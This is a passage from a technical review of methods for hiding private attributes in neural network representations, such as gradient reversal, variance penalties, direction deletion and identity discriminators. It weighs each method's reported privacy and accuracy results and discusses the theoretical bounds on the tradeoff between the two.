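| AG news, 4 topics | 76.5, 33.7 | −14.5, +14.5 | −2.5, +8.6 | +0.2, −7.8 |
| DW news, 20 topics | 44.3, 78.3 | −5.7, +21.7 | −5.4, +18.4 | +5.9, +13.1 |
| Blog posts, 10 topics | 58.3, 40.8 | −0.8, +3.4 | −0.2, +1.2 | +1.1, +0.9 |

On AG news, multidetasking hid the names but lowered accuracy to 62.0%, only about four points above always guessing the most common topic. Coavoux and colleagues think this is because names and topics are strongly correlated. An article that names a president is probably about politics, so hiding the name also hides evidence about the topic. Adversarial generation kept the accuracy but made the names easier to recover, raising the attacker's F1 from 66.3 to 74.1.

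Adversarial generation improved both accuracy and privacy on DW news, a set of articles from the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Coavoux and colleagues suggest that it prevented overfitting, which is plausible with 20 topics and only 5,435 training articles.

The results on the two news collections may differ partly because of text length. The rebuilding loss is a sum over characters, and the DW network read the text of each article while the AG network read only a title and a short description. Coavoux and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 1 and tried no other values, so the pressure to hide the text was probably much stronger on DW news.

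With multidetasking, privacy on DW news rose from 78.3 to 100, which means the attacker's F1 was zero. An attacker gets this score by answering "no" for every name, which is a sensible guess if each name appears in fewer than half of the articles. The vector may therefore still have contained information about the names, as with the collapsed attackers on Trustpilot reviews.

Representations of Trustpilot reviews leaked little about gender and age even without a defence. Averaged over both attributes and five countries, the attackers' accuracy was only 2.7 points above the majority-class baseline. The defences changed privacy by between −0.4 and +2.2 points and rating accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.9 points. Most of these changes are within sampling error.

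Coavoux and colleagues also tried adding the writer's gender and age to the start of each review, as a shop might do to improve its predictions. This raised the leak in the Danish reviews to 11.9 points. Multidetasking reduced the leak by 4.4 points, adversarial generation by 6.0 and declustering by 7.6. But in the French reviews, adversarial generation made the attacker 6.4 points more accurate, and declustering made it 18.2 points more accurate.

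They recommend multidetasking in most cases, because its gains were more stable and it needs the least computation. Over the 13 comparisons, multidetasking reduced privacy twice, by at most 0.3 points, while adversarial generation reduced it four times, by up to 7.8. They still consider adversarial generation the more general method, since nobody has to specify the private facts. But they tested it only on names, gender and age, so we don't know whether it protects anything else.

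### Sending only what the main task uses

In a more direct approach, Samragh and colleagues work out what information the server doesn't use and delete it on the phone. The server's part of the network usually starts by multiplying the vector z by a weight matrix W. If W turns 128 numbers into 64, at least 64 independent directions in z have no effect on the result, so the phone can remove them without changing the server's output. This addresses one of the gaps in the argument for perturbations, which don't remove what the classifier ignores.

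The phone can also delete directions of z that affect the server's result only slightly. The singular value decomposition of W splits z into independent directions and gives the factor s by which W stretches each one. Moving z by γ along a direction changes the result by γ × s, so the phone deletes the directions with the smallest s first. It stops when the result has changed as much as the user will accept, then sends what is left.

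In the two-unit example, the satisfaction classifier computes 1 × unit 1 + 0.4 × unit 2, so the app would send a single number proportional to that sum. Customers at (1, 1) and (1.4, 0) both get 1.4, so the server can't tell them apart. But a customer over 45 at (1, 1) gets 1.4 and one under 45 at (1, −1) gets 0.6, so whatever the classifier learns from age still reaches the server.

Samragh and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles in photographs of celebrities, kept only one direction of its vector and trained a new attacker for each of six other attributes. For comparison, they trained a second network against a discriminator for gender. That network hid gender but left heavy makeup and lipstick readable, although both are closely related to gender in such photographs. The single direction hid all three and detected smiles more accurately than the second network. However, it failed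 to hide high cheekbones and an open mouth, which tend to go with smiling.

Whether someone is smiling is a yes-or-no question, and a single direction gives the server little more than the answer. A task with more possible answers would need more directions, which could leak more information about other attributes.

### Pulling each class together

Another label-free method changes the training instead. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, penalise the spread of vectors within each main-task class. In each batch, the method computes the average vector of every class, blends it with the average from earlier batches, and adds each example's distance from its class average to the loss. An extra term trains the classifier to label the averages correctly.

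Suppose one unit is +1 for satisfied customers over 45 and −1 for satisfied customers under 45, in equal numbers. The class average on that unit is 0, so the penalty pulls both groups towards 0, and the encoder can satisfy the penalty by dropping the unit, without anyone having to specify age. The penalty acts directly on the vector, unlike perturbation penalties, which act on the network's outputs.

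Masoudian and colleagues trained five new two-layer attackers on each finished network. The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy, then the main-task accuracy, in per cent, for networks built on the language model BERT.

| Main task and attribute | Guessing | No defence | Discriminator with labels | Variance penalty, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, gender | 50 | 67.0, 84.3 | 61.9, 84.2 | 59.2, 84.0 |
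| Hate speech, race | 50 | 93.3, 80.0 | 75.6, 79.8 | 66.7, 81.7 |
| Mention, gender | 50 | 70.7, 92.4 | 54.2, 92.2 | 54.4, 91.3 |
| Mention, age (5 groups) | 20 | 42.4, 92.4 | 21.7, 92.1 | 21.9, 91.3 |

The penalty matched or beat the discriminator without using attribute labels, and it reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 points. With a second language model, RoBERTa, the attackers did worse against the penalty than against the discriminator in all four tests. These results are the best evidence so far that training can protect attributes nobody listed.

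Before relying on it, I would still want to see the discriminators tuned and the attackers tested on rescaled vectors. The discriminators had a fixed λ of 1, although the best λ varies widely between networks, so tuning might have improved them. Rescaling matters because an encoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking differences without removing them. If the age unit is +0.01 and −0.01 instead of +1 and −1, its contribution to the penalty falls by 99%, but an attacker can multiply the unit by 100 and read age as easily as before. The attackers trained for 40 passes at a low learning rate, and if nobody rescaled the vectors first, they could have missed differences that small. Even in the published results, attackers predicted race 17 points better than guessing in the hate-speech test.

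### Identity as a stand-in

A shop that doesn't know its customers' ages usually knows which reviews came from the same account. In *Unified Adversarial Training for Bias Mitigation and Privacy Preservation*, Vuagniaux, Dia and colleagues use this kind of label to train a discriminator to predict which person a sample came from. Skin colour, hair and face shape all help to identify someone, so an encoder that hides identity should lose those traits too, without anyone listing them.

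The reasoning is sound for traits that don't change, because a vector that revealed nothing about who someone is couldn't reveal their sex or year of birth. But it also couldn't reveal gender, which was the main task in the first experiment. The discriminator and the main task therefore conflict, and a small λ (0.1) sets the compromise between them. The argument also doesn't cover traits that vary from day to day, such as mood. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a similar split on photographs of celebrities. Its privacy training made gender much harder to predict, because gender correlates strongly with the private information, but left gestures easy to predict.

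Vuagniaux and colleagues trained networks to predict gender from between 500 and 100,000 photographs of people listed on the film site IMDb. With 500 photographs, accuracy on people the network had never seen was 67.7% when identity was hidden and 64.1% when it was not. Results varied by about three points between runs, so the gain is uncertain. With the largest training sets, the networks all reached about 96%, whether or not identity was hidden. Hiding identity seems to work as a regulariser only when there are few people to learn from.

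By contrast, protection improved privacy only with larger training sets. With small ones, an attacker that predicted age was wrong by about 14 years on average, whether or not the network was protected. With larger ones, its average error on the protected network rose to as much as 19.5 years, higher than on the unprotected network.

An average error of 19.5 years is suspiciously large. If ages were spread evenly, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of a quarter of the range, so an error of 19.5 years would require a range of 78 years. Real ages are more clustered, so the attacker probably did worse than a constant guess. It was trained alongside the network, on vectors that kept changing, and its loss treated each age as a separate category and gave no credit for near misses. A new attacker trained to minimise the error in years might do much better.

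A second experiment estimated people's pulse from videos of them. Protection lowered the loss on new people from 2.46 to 2.06 when the training set had 10 people and from 0.97 to 0.67 when it had 30, but raised it from −0.27 to −0.16 when it had 79 (lower is better). Vuagniaux and colleagues also trained a decoder to rebuild the input images from the vectors. Its average error was 0.87 on the unprotected networks and 2.38 on the protected ones. They don't give the error for always outputting the average image. If they had scaled the pixels to a variance of 1, as is common, that error would be 1, and the decoder would have done worse on the protected networks than if it had ignored the vectors.

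Song and Shmatikov had already tested a similar defence against an attacker trained afterwards. Their network also predicted gender from faces, while a discriminator was trained to identify the person. Without protection, the attacker identified the right person out of about 500 in 33.65% of cases. Adversarial training reduced this only to 30.23%, against 1.42% for always guessing the most common person. Identity is hard to hide, and if the vector still reveals it, the vector probably also reveals the traits that go with it.

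### Training with few, borrowed or guessed labels

The shop might have age labels for some customers. Han and colleagues noticed that the main classifier and the discriminator don't need to learn from the same examples. The main-task loss can use every review, while the discriminator and its reversed gradient use only reviews whose writers stated their age.

One experiment compared networks on 100,000 tweets, with sentiment as the main task and race as the attribute. It measured accuracy and fairness, defined as the gap between the two groups in how often the network recognised a positive tweet. Race labels for 10% of the tweets worked about as well as labels for all of them. With 1%, the gap still shrank, but accuracy fell more. In a hate-speech task on about 31,000 tweets, with age as the attribute, labels for 0.1% of the tweets worked almost as well as labels for all of them. That would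 be about 31 tweets, too few to teach a discriminator much about how older people write, so part of the benefit may come from something other than hiding age.

A discriminator trained on race labels from the hate-speech tweets also helped to reduce the gap in the sentiment network, though less than race labels for 1% of the sentiment tweets did.

Han and colleagues did not train attackers on the finished vectors, and there is reason to doubt that the vectors were private. The sentiment network had the same design as the one in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, where attackers still identified race from the hidden layer about 85% of the time. The method also reduces the work of labelling, but it protects only attributes that someone has named.

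Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a method for fair classification on celebrity photographs, measuring the gap between groups in how often the network gave a positive prediction. Ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 points. The method reduced it to 21.8 points with 10% of the attribute labels missing and 28.0 with 30% missing. With 10% of the labels wrong, the gap was 28.3, and with 30% wrong, the method gave no benefit.

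A classifier can sometimes fill in the missing labels. *FairLLaVA* (2026) found that existing classifiers could infer patients' sex from chest X-rays taken at hospitals outside their training data, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.98, and their age to within six or seven years on average. But *Grad2Fair* (2026) warns that inferred attributes often differ from the true ones and can leave a network less fair than before. This approach also raises a privacy problem, because a shop, for example, would have to infer facts that its customers chose not to give.

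### Label-free methods tested only for fairness

*Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces attribute labels with the short descriptions people write about themselves on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The main task is to predict whether other users rated an answer as helpful. The paper's method, H-SAL, turns both the answer and its writer's description into vectors, finds the 50 directions in the answer vectors that vary most closely with the descriptions, and deletes them. This single deletion is meant to cover every attribute a description hints at, such as country, reputation or name.

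Shao and colleagues compared H-SAL with a version that uses attribute labels, on five attributes in four communities. H-SAL left a smaller gap between groups in 13 of the 20 comparisons and a larger one in five. For example, it reduced the gap between countries on Stack Overflow from 11.5 points to 2.0, while the labelled version reduced it to 3.4. H-SAL also reduced accuracy more, by about 1.8 points on average compared with 0.6. It deleted far more directions than the labelled version, which probably accounts for part of both differences. Shao and colleagues didn't train attackers to recover the attributes from the edited vectors, and deleting directions leaves any nonlinear traces in place.

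*EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tested the variance penalty of Masoudian and colleagues for fairness, along with 12 other methods. The task was to recognise emotions in speech, with training data in which one gender outnumbered the other 20 to 1 for each emotion. Like the penalty, four of the other methods used no gender labels. Most of these four train a second network that learns the easy shortcuts in the data, and give less weight to the examples this network gets right. This changes what the main network learns from, but does not require the vector to lose information about gender.

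On podcast recordings, the gap between men and women in how often the network detected an emotion was 0.19 with ordinary training and 0.18 with the variance penalty, the best result without gender labels. Giving more weight to the rarer gender, which requires those labels, cut the gap to 0.08. With a different speech model, the penalty widened the gap from 0.18 to 0.25. On recordings of actors, the penalty narrowed the gap with both models, from 0.28 to 0.21 with one and from 0.25 to 0.17 with the other.

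A discriminator with gender labels did far worse by this measure, raising the gap on podcasts from 0.19 to 0.52. But it made the network predict each emotion about equally often for men and women, cutting the gap in prediction rates from 0.12 to 0.03. Lin and colleagues suspect that removing gender disrupted the relationships between emotions that occur together. They trained no attackers, so their results don't contradict the variance penalty's success at hiding attributes in text. The underlying speech models were also fixed, so the penalty could change only a small part of the network.

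## How much accuracy must privacy cost?

Hiding an attribute has barely reduced accuracy in some tests, such as gradient reversal on customer reviews. It has removed most of the network's skill at its main task in others, such as hiding names in one news collection. Methods and settings explain part of this difference, and the rest depends on how closely the attribute is related to the main-task label in the data.

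If the shop's older and younger customers are equally likely to be satisfied, a vector that held only the customer's satisfaction would be perfect for the main task and useless for guessing age. In principle, then, hiding age would not reduce accuracy, though a real encoder might still lose some, for example if the two age groups use the same words differently. But if 60% of older customers are satisfied and only 20% of younger ones, even that vector gives an attacker a good clue about age.

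### The lowest possible price

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how much accuracy must be lost to hide an attribute perfectly in cases like this, where the main task is yes-or-no and the attribute has two values. The minimum loss depends on the base rates, the share of each group with a positive label. In the shop these are 0.6 and 0.2.

If the predictions are independent of age, the classifier must answer "satisfied" for the same share p of each group. Take 100 older customers, of whom 60 are satisfied. If the classifier labels 50 of them satisfied, at least 10 labels are wrong, however well it chooses the 50. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its base rate and p:

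error (over 45) ≥ |0.6 − p|

error (under 45) ≥ |p − 0.2|

Wherever p lies, its distances to 0.6 and 0.2 can't add up to less than the distance between those two numbers. This gives

error (over 45) + error (under 45) ≥ |0.6 − 0.2| = 0.4.

The average of the two error rates is at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.2 or more. The general bound has the same form, with the difference between any two base rates on the right-hand side.

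| Share of each group labelled "satisfied" (p) | Lowest error, over 45 | Lowest error, under 45 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Changing p between 0.2 and 0.6 moves errors from one group to the other without reducing the total. The proof uses only the predictions, so the bound holds for any method, including discriminators, perturbations and noise. It also applies to a vector that is independent of age, because every prediction from such a vector is independent of age.

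### What the bound leaves out

The bound gives the two groups' error rates equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are over 45, and the classifier labels 60% of each group satisfied. It could make no mistakes on the older customers and 40 on the 100 younger ones, for an overall error of 4%. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can be small even when the smaller group's error is large.

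The basic bound also assumes perfect hiding. For partial hiding, Zhao and Gordon subtract from the base-rate difference a measure of how far apart the two groups' vectors are. This distance is the same as the best possible attacker's advantage: the share of over-45s it labels correctly minus the share of under-45s it wrongly labels "over 45". The advantage is twice the attacker's balanced accuracy minus 1, so for the shop the bound becomes

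average group error ≥ 0.7 − balanced accuracy of the best possible attacker.

| Best attacker's balanced accuracy | Lowest average group error |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 20% |
| 55% | 15% |
| 60% | 10% |
| 65% | 5% |
| 70% | 0% |

In this range, each one-point reduction in the best attacker's accuracy lowers the average accuracy of the predictions by at least one point. The required loss reaches zero when the attacker's accuracy is 70%. An attacker who knows only whether a customer is satisfied, and answers "over 45" if so, is right for 60% of the older customers and 80% of the younger ones, an average of 70%. A shop that wants perfect predictions therefore has to accept an attacker who is at least 70% accurate.

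The formula can also show that an attacker is weak. If a developer reported an average group error of 5% and an attacker accuracy of 52%, a better attacker would have to exist. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Chi and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar bound in terms of the attacker's advantage. This bound is looser for the shop, where perfect hiding gives a minimum sum of errors of only 0.06.

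Finally, the bound limits the total error, not the extra error that protection causes. Real classifiers make mistakes anyway, so a network may be able to hide an attribute by making different mistakes instead of more of them. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census data to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the bound is 19.7 points. The unprotected network's two error rates already added up to 27.5. They then trained against a discriminator with increasing values of λ:

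| λ | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap between the groups' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 |

At λ = 5, most of the gap had gone and the overall error had risen by 0.9 points. Raising λ to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and closed the gap by only 0.4 more. Always answering "below $50,000" would be wrong 24.6% of the time, so at λ = 50 the network had lost half of its advantage over that baseline. The gap is measured on the predictions, and an attacker may be able to read more about the protected attribute from the vectors.

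The bound does not apply to some weaker goals. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that requiring equal error rates for both groups, unlike requiring equal shares of positive predictions, allows a perfect predictor. SPLINCE, a linear eraser, preserves the covariance between the vector and the main-task label. It can keep more information about the label because it blocks only linear attackers.

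### Which information has to go?

Hiding an attribute perfectly doesn't have to damage everything else in the vector. Simai and colleagues made artificial data with three hidden quantities and tied one of them more and more closely to the attribute. After their method erased the attribute, attackers could guess it no better than chance, however strong the tie. The two unrelated quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became gradually harder to recover as its link to the attribute grew.

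*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on the information that can survive perfect erasure. If X is the original vector and A is the attribute, the limit is H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A. For example, if a vector holds 10 bits and the attribute accounts for 1 of them, at most 9 bits can survive. Losing that one bit can still reduce accuracy on a yes-or-no main task, because the task needs at most one bit and the lost bit may overlap with it.

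### A cheap and an expensive attribute in the same photographs

In *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021), Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti tested both situations on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They compared ordinary adversarial training, a variant that takes an extra gradient step, and their own method, which uses a formula to find the best discriminator and main classifier for the current vectors, so only the encoder needs gradient training. They then froze each encoder and trained new classifiers on its vectors.

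The first test used smile detection as the main task and gender as the protected attribute, with a correlation of 0.02. All the methods hid gender without any loss of accuracy on the main task. The second test used detection of high cheekbones as the main task and smiling as the protected attribute, with a correlation of 0.45. Smiling raises the cheeks, so the two are hard to separate, and every method had to give up accuracy to hide the smile.

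The methods did not all lose the same amount of accuracy, though. Ordinary adversarial training reached only a small part of the range of trade-offs between accuracy and privacy, and its results varied a lot between runs. The formula-based method was more stable and found better trade-offs. A large loss of accuracy may therefore come from poor training as well as from the correlation between the protected attribute and the task label.

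The published correlations may understate how closely the attributes are related. Sadeghi and colleagues also give a correlation of 0.03 between income and gender in the census data, but Zhao and Gordon's base rates imply an ordinary correlation of 0.21, whose square is 0.05. If the published figures are squares, the two pairs of face attributes would have ordinary correlations of about 0.14 and 0.67. The contrast between the pairs would remain, but hiding gender would reduce accuracy even in principle.

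### Hiding the exact class while keeping the general one

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* tested a more extreme overlap on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of animals, objects and scenes fall into 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The main task was to recognise the superclass, and the "protected attribute" was the exact class.

The method splits the vector into one part for the main task and another that captures private information, which the system then discards. The encoder also learns to make the discriminator uncertain, mainly between classes that look alike. The paper calls this focal entropy, whereas plain entropy spreads the uncertainty evenly over all classes.

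The paper's ideal is 100% accuracy on the superclass and 1% for the attacker, but no method can reach both, because an attacker who knows the superclass can pick one of its five classes at random and be right 20% of the time. The last column applies this rule to each method's accuracy.

| Method | Superclass accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on the class | Expected from the predicted superclass alone |
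|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising the discriminator's loss | 74% | 80% | 15% |
| Plain entropy | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| An earlier kernel method | 80% | 16% | 16% |
| Focal entropy | 82% | 16% | 16% |

With focal entropy, the attacker did no better than someone who knew only the network's answer, so almost all of the remaining leak was unavoidable at that accuracy. Focal entropy kept 12 points more accuracy than plain entropy for the same attacker score. Its lead over the kernel method is only two points, and the figures in the first and third rows come from other papers, so the networks and attackers may differ. In the published trade-off curves, focal entropy's advantage is largest where accuracy is high.

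On CelebA, the goal was to predict 40 attributes, such as glasses or a smile, while hiding which of 10,177 people was in the photograph. Without the adversarial loss, the network predicted the attributes with 91% accuracy and an attacker identified the person 75.1% of the time. With the loss, the network's accuracy was 90% and the attacker identified the person 0.7% of the time. An attacker with about twice the capacity succeeded 0.9% of the time.

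That one-point drop in accuracy is larger than it looks, because many of the attributes are rare. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about 80% of the time, so the network lost roughly a tenth of its advantage over guessing.

Although this training made gender harder to predict, it could still be predicted with 95.8% accuracy from the part of the vector that the system keeps, compared with 58% for always guessing "woman". A vector can hide identity and still reveal gender, because knowing someone's gender only roughly halves a list of 10,177 people. Gender was also one of the 40 attributes that the network was trained to predict, so training encouraged the encoder to keep it.

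### Hiding the speaker in clinical recordings

Yan, Simons and Urovi (2026), in *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations*, applied gradient reversal to daily voice recordings that Dutch patients sent in through a phone app. (COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and an exacerbation is a sustained worsening of symptoms.) The network was trained to detect an exacerbation or identify the disease causing it, while a discriminator was trained to recognise the speaker.

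| Task | Speaker accuracy, before and after | AUC for the diagnosis, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Exacerbation, with the same patients in training and test data | 0.67, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Exacerbation, on new patients | 0.69, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| Asthma or COPD, on new patients | 0.75, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.73 |

The AUC didn't change significantly on the first two tasks and rose significantly on the third. But the speaker accuracy is a poor measure of privacy. Yan and colleagues calculated it by comparing every pair of test recordings and judging two recordings to be from the same person if their vectors were similar enough. If the 56 speakers contributed equally, about 98% of pairs would come from different people, so always answering "different" would be about 98% accurate. The fall from 0.67 to 0.60 could therefore partly mean that the similarity threshold suited the new vectors less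 well.

A second measure, which compares the spread between speakers' average vectors with the total spread, supports the method better. It fell by a third on the first task and by about a fifth on the others, so the vectors seem to separate speakers less clearly than before. However, Yan and colleagues did not train a new attacker, which might still recognise speakers well.

They tried five values of λ, from 0.01 to 1, and again found a trade-off, as settings with a higher AUC tended to hide the speaker less. They chose λ on validation data using both measures, and the chosen settings lost little accuracy compared with the unprotected network.

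### Why protection sometimes improves accuracy

None of this conflicts with the bound, which limits the accuracy of the best possible classifier. A network trained on little data is usually far from that limit, so protection can improve its accuracy by removing a misleading shortcut.

The asthma and COPD task probably offered such a shortcut. The training recordings came from only 12 patients, each of whom presumably had one of the two diseases. A network could do well in training by memorising which voice went with which disease, but this wouldn't help with a new patient. After adversarial training, the network relied less on pitch and on features that reflect the shape of the vocal tract. On a separate set of English recordings from 22 patients, the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.92.

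The explanation isn't proven, because speaker accuracy barely changed on the task where diagnosis improved most. The test set for that task also included only five patients, so a different five could give a different result.

The same reasoning applies when customers differ from those in the training data. Suppose the shop trains its network in a country where 60% of older customers and 20% of younger ones are satisfied, then opens in a country where the rates are reversed. If the age groups are equal in size, predicting that older customers are satisfied and younger ones are not would be right 70% of the time in the first country and 30% in the second. A network that hid age and relied on wording that was right 65% of the time in both countries would be slightly less accurate in the first but much more accurate in the second.

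Perturbations can help similarly by discouraging the network from relying on weak cues that happen to work in the training data. The improvement should shrink as the training data grows and comes to resemble the people the network will serve. When Vuagniaux and colleagues hid identity in face photographs, any gain with 500 training photographs disappeared with large training sets.

### Comparing whole curves

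Most of these methods have a setting that trades accuracy for privacy, so a single result may say more about the setting than about the method. Consider two invented methods, each trained at three strengths:

| Strength | Method A: main task, attacker | Method B: main task, attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80%, 75% | 79%, 70% |
| Medium | 78%, 62% | 77%, 66% |
| Strong | 70%, 55% | 74%, 54% |

A is better on both counts at the medium setting, but B is at the strong setting. Two papers could each honestly report one row and reach opposite conclusions. A developer who needs the attacker below 56% should choose B.

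Sadeghi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the face data. They trained each method at 11 values of λ, from 0 to 1, and repeated the training with five random starts. The new classifiers were the same size for every method. They plotted the main-task score against the attacker's and summarised each curve by its hypervolume, the area of the plot covered by results that the method matches or beats. A larger area is better, and less variation between runs means the method is more reliable. The area includes compromises that no developer would choose, so it can't replace the curve.

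How the attacker is scored also matters. On the census data, Sadeghi and colleagues' attacker scored 67.38% in all five runs on their own method, so it was probably predicting "man" every time, like the collapsed attackers on customer reviews. They conclude that their method leaked almost nothing about gender, but accuracy would not reveal a leak through income, because men are the majority among both high earners (85%) and low earners (62%). Predicting "man" only for high earners would give a balanced accuracy of 60%, so a curve drawn with balanced accuracy or AUC could look quite different.

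Akbari and colleagues plotted the full trade-off curve for each method and found that the loss of accuracy also depends on the model that produces the vectors. Erasing gender from biographies reduced accuracy in predicting professions noticeably more with vectors from BERT, an older model, than with vectors from DeepSeek, a model with 7 billion parameters. The loss was mild with DeepSeek vectors when profession labels guided the erasure. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and isn't necessarily inherent in the real world. That is reasonable for the part of the loss above the bound, but no model can remove the part that comes from different base rates.

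In another test, Akbari and colleagues skewed a set of tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were not. Accuracy fell further as the skew increased, which they attribute to a biased estimate of how race and sentiment are related. A simpler explanation may be the difference in base rates between the groups. If the test tweets had the same skew, 80% of one group and 20% of the other would be happy, and perfectly hiding race would force an average error of at least 30% across the two groups.

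Zhao, Chi and colleagues compared nine methods, including differential privacy noise, on census data and face images. The noise either removed useful and private information together or left both in place. Gradient reversal hid attributes well and was often more stable at large λ than a method that maximises the discriminator's entropy.

In perturbation-based regularisation, the perturbation size ε plays the role of λ, but equal values of ε and λ are not comparable. The two approaches can be compared only by sweeping both settings and comparing main-task accuracy at the same attacker score. The hospital study and the review study each report a single setting for their perturbation method, so each gives one point on a trade-off curve that has not been plotted in full.
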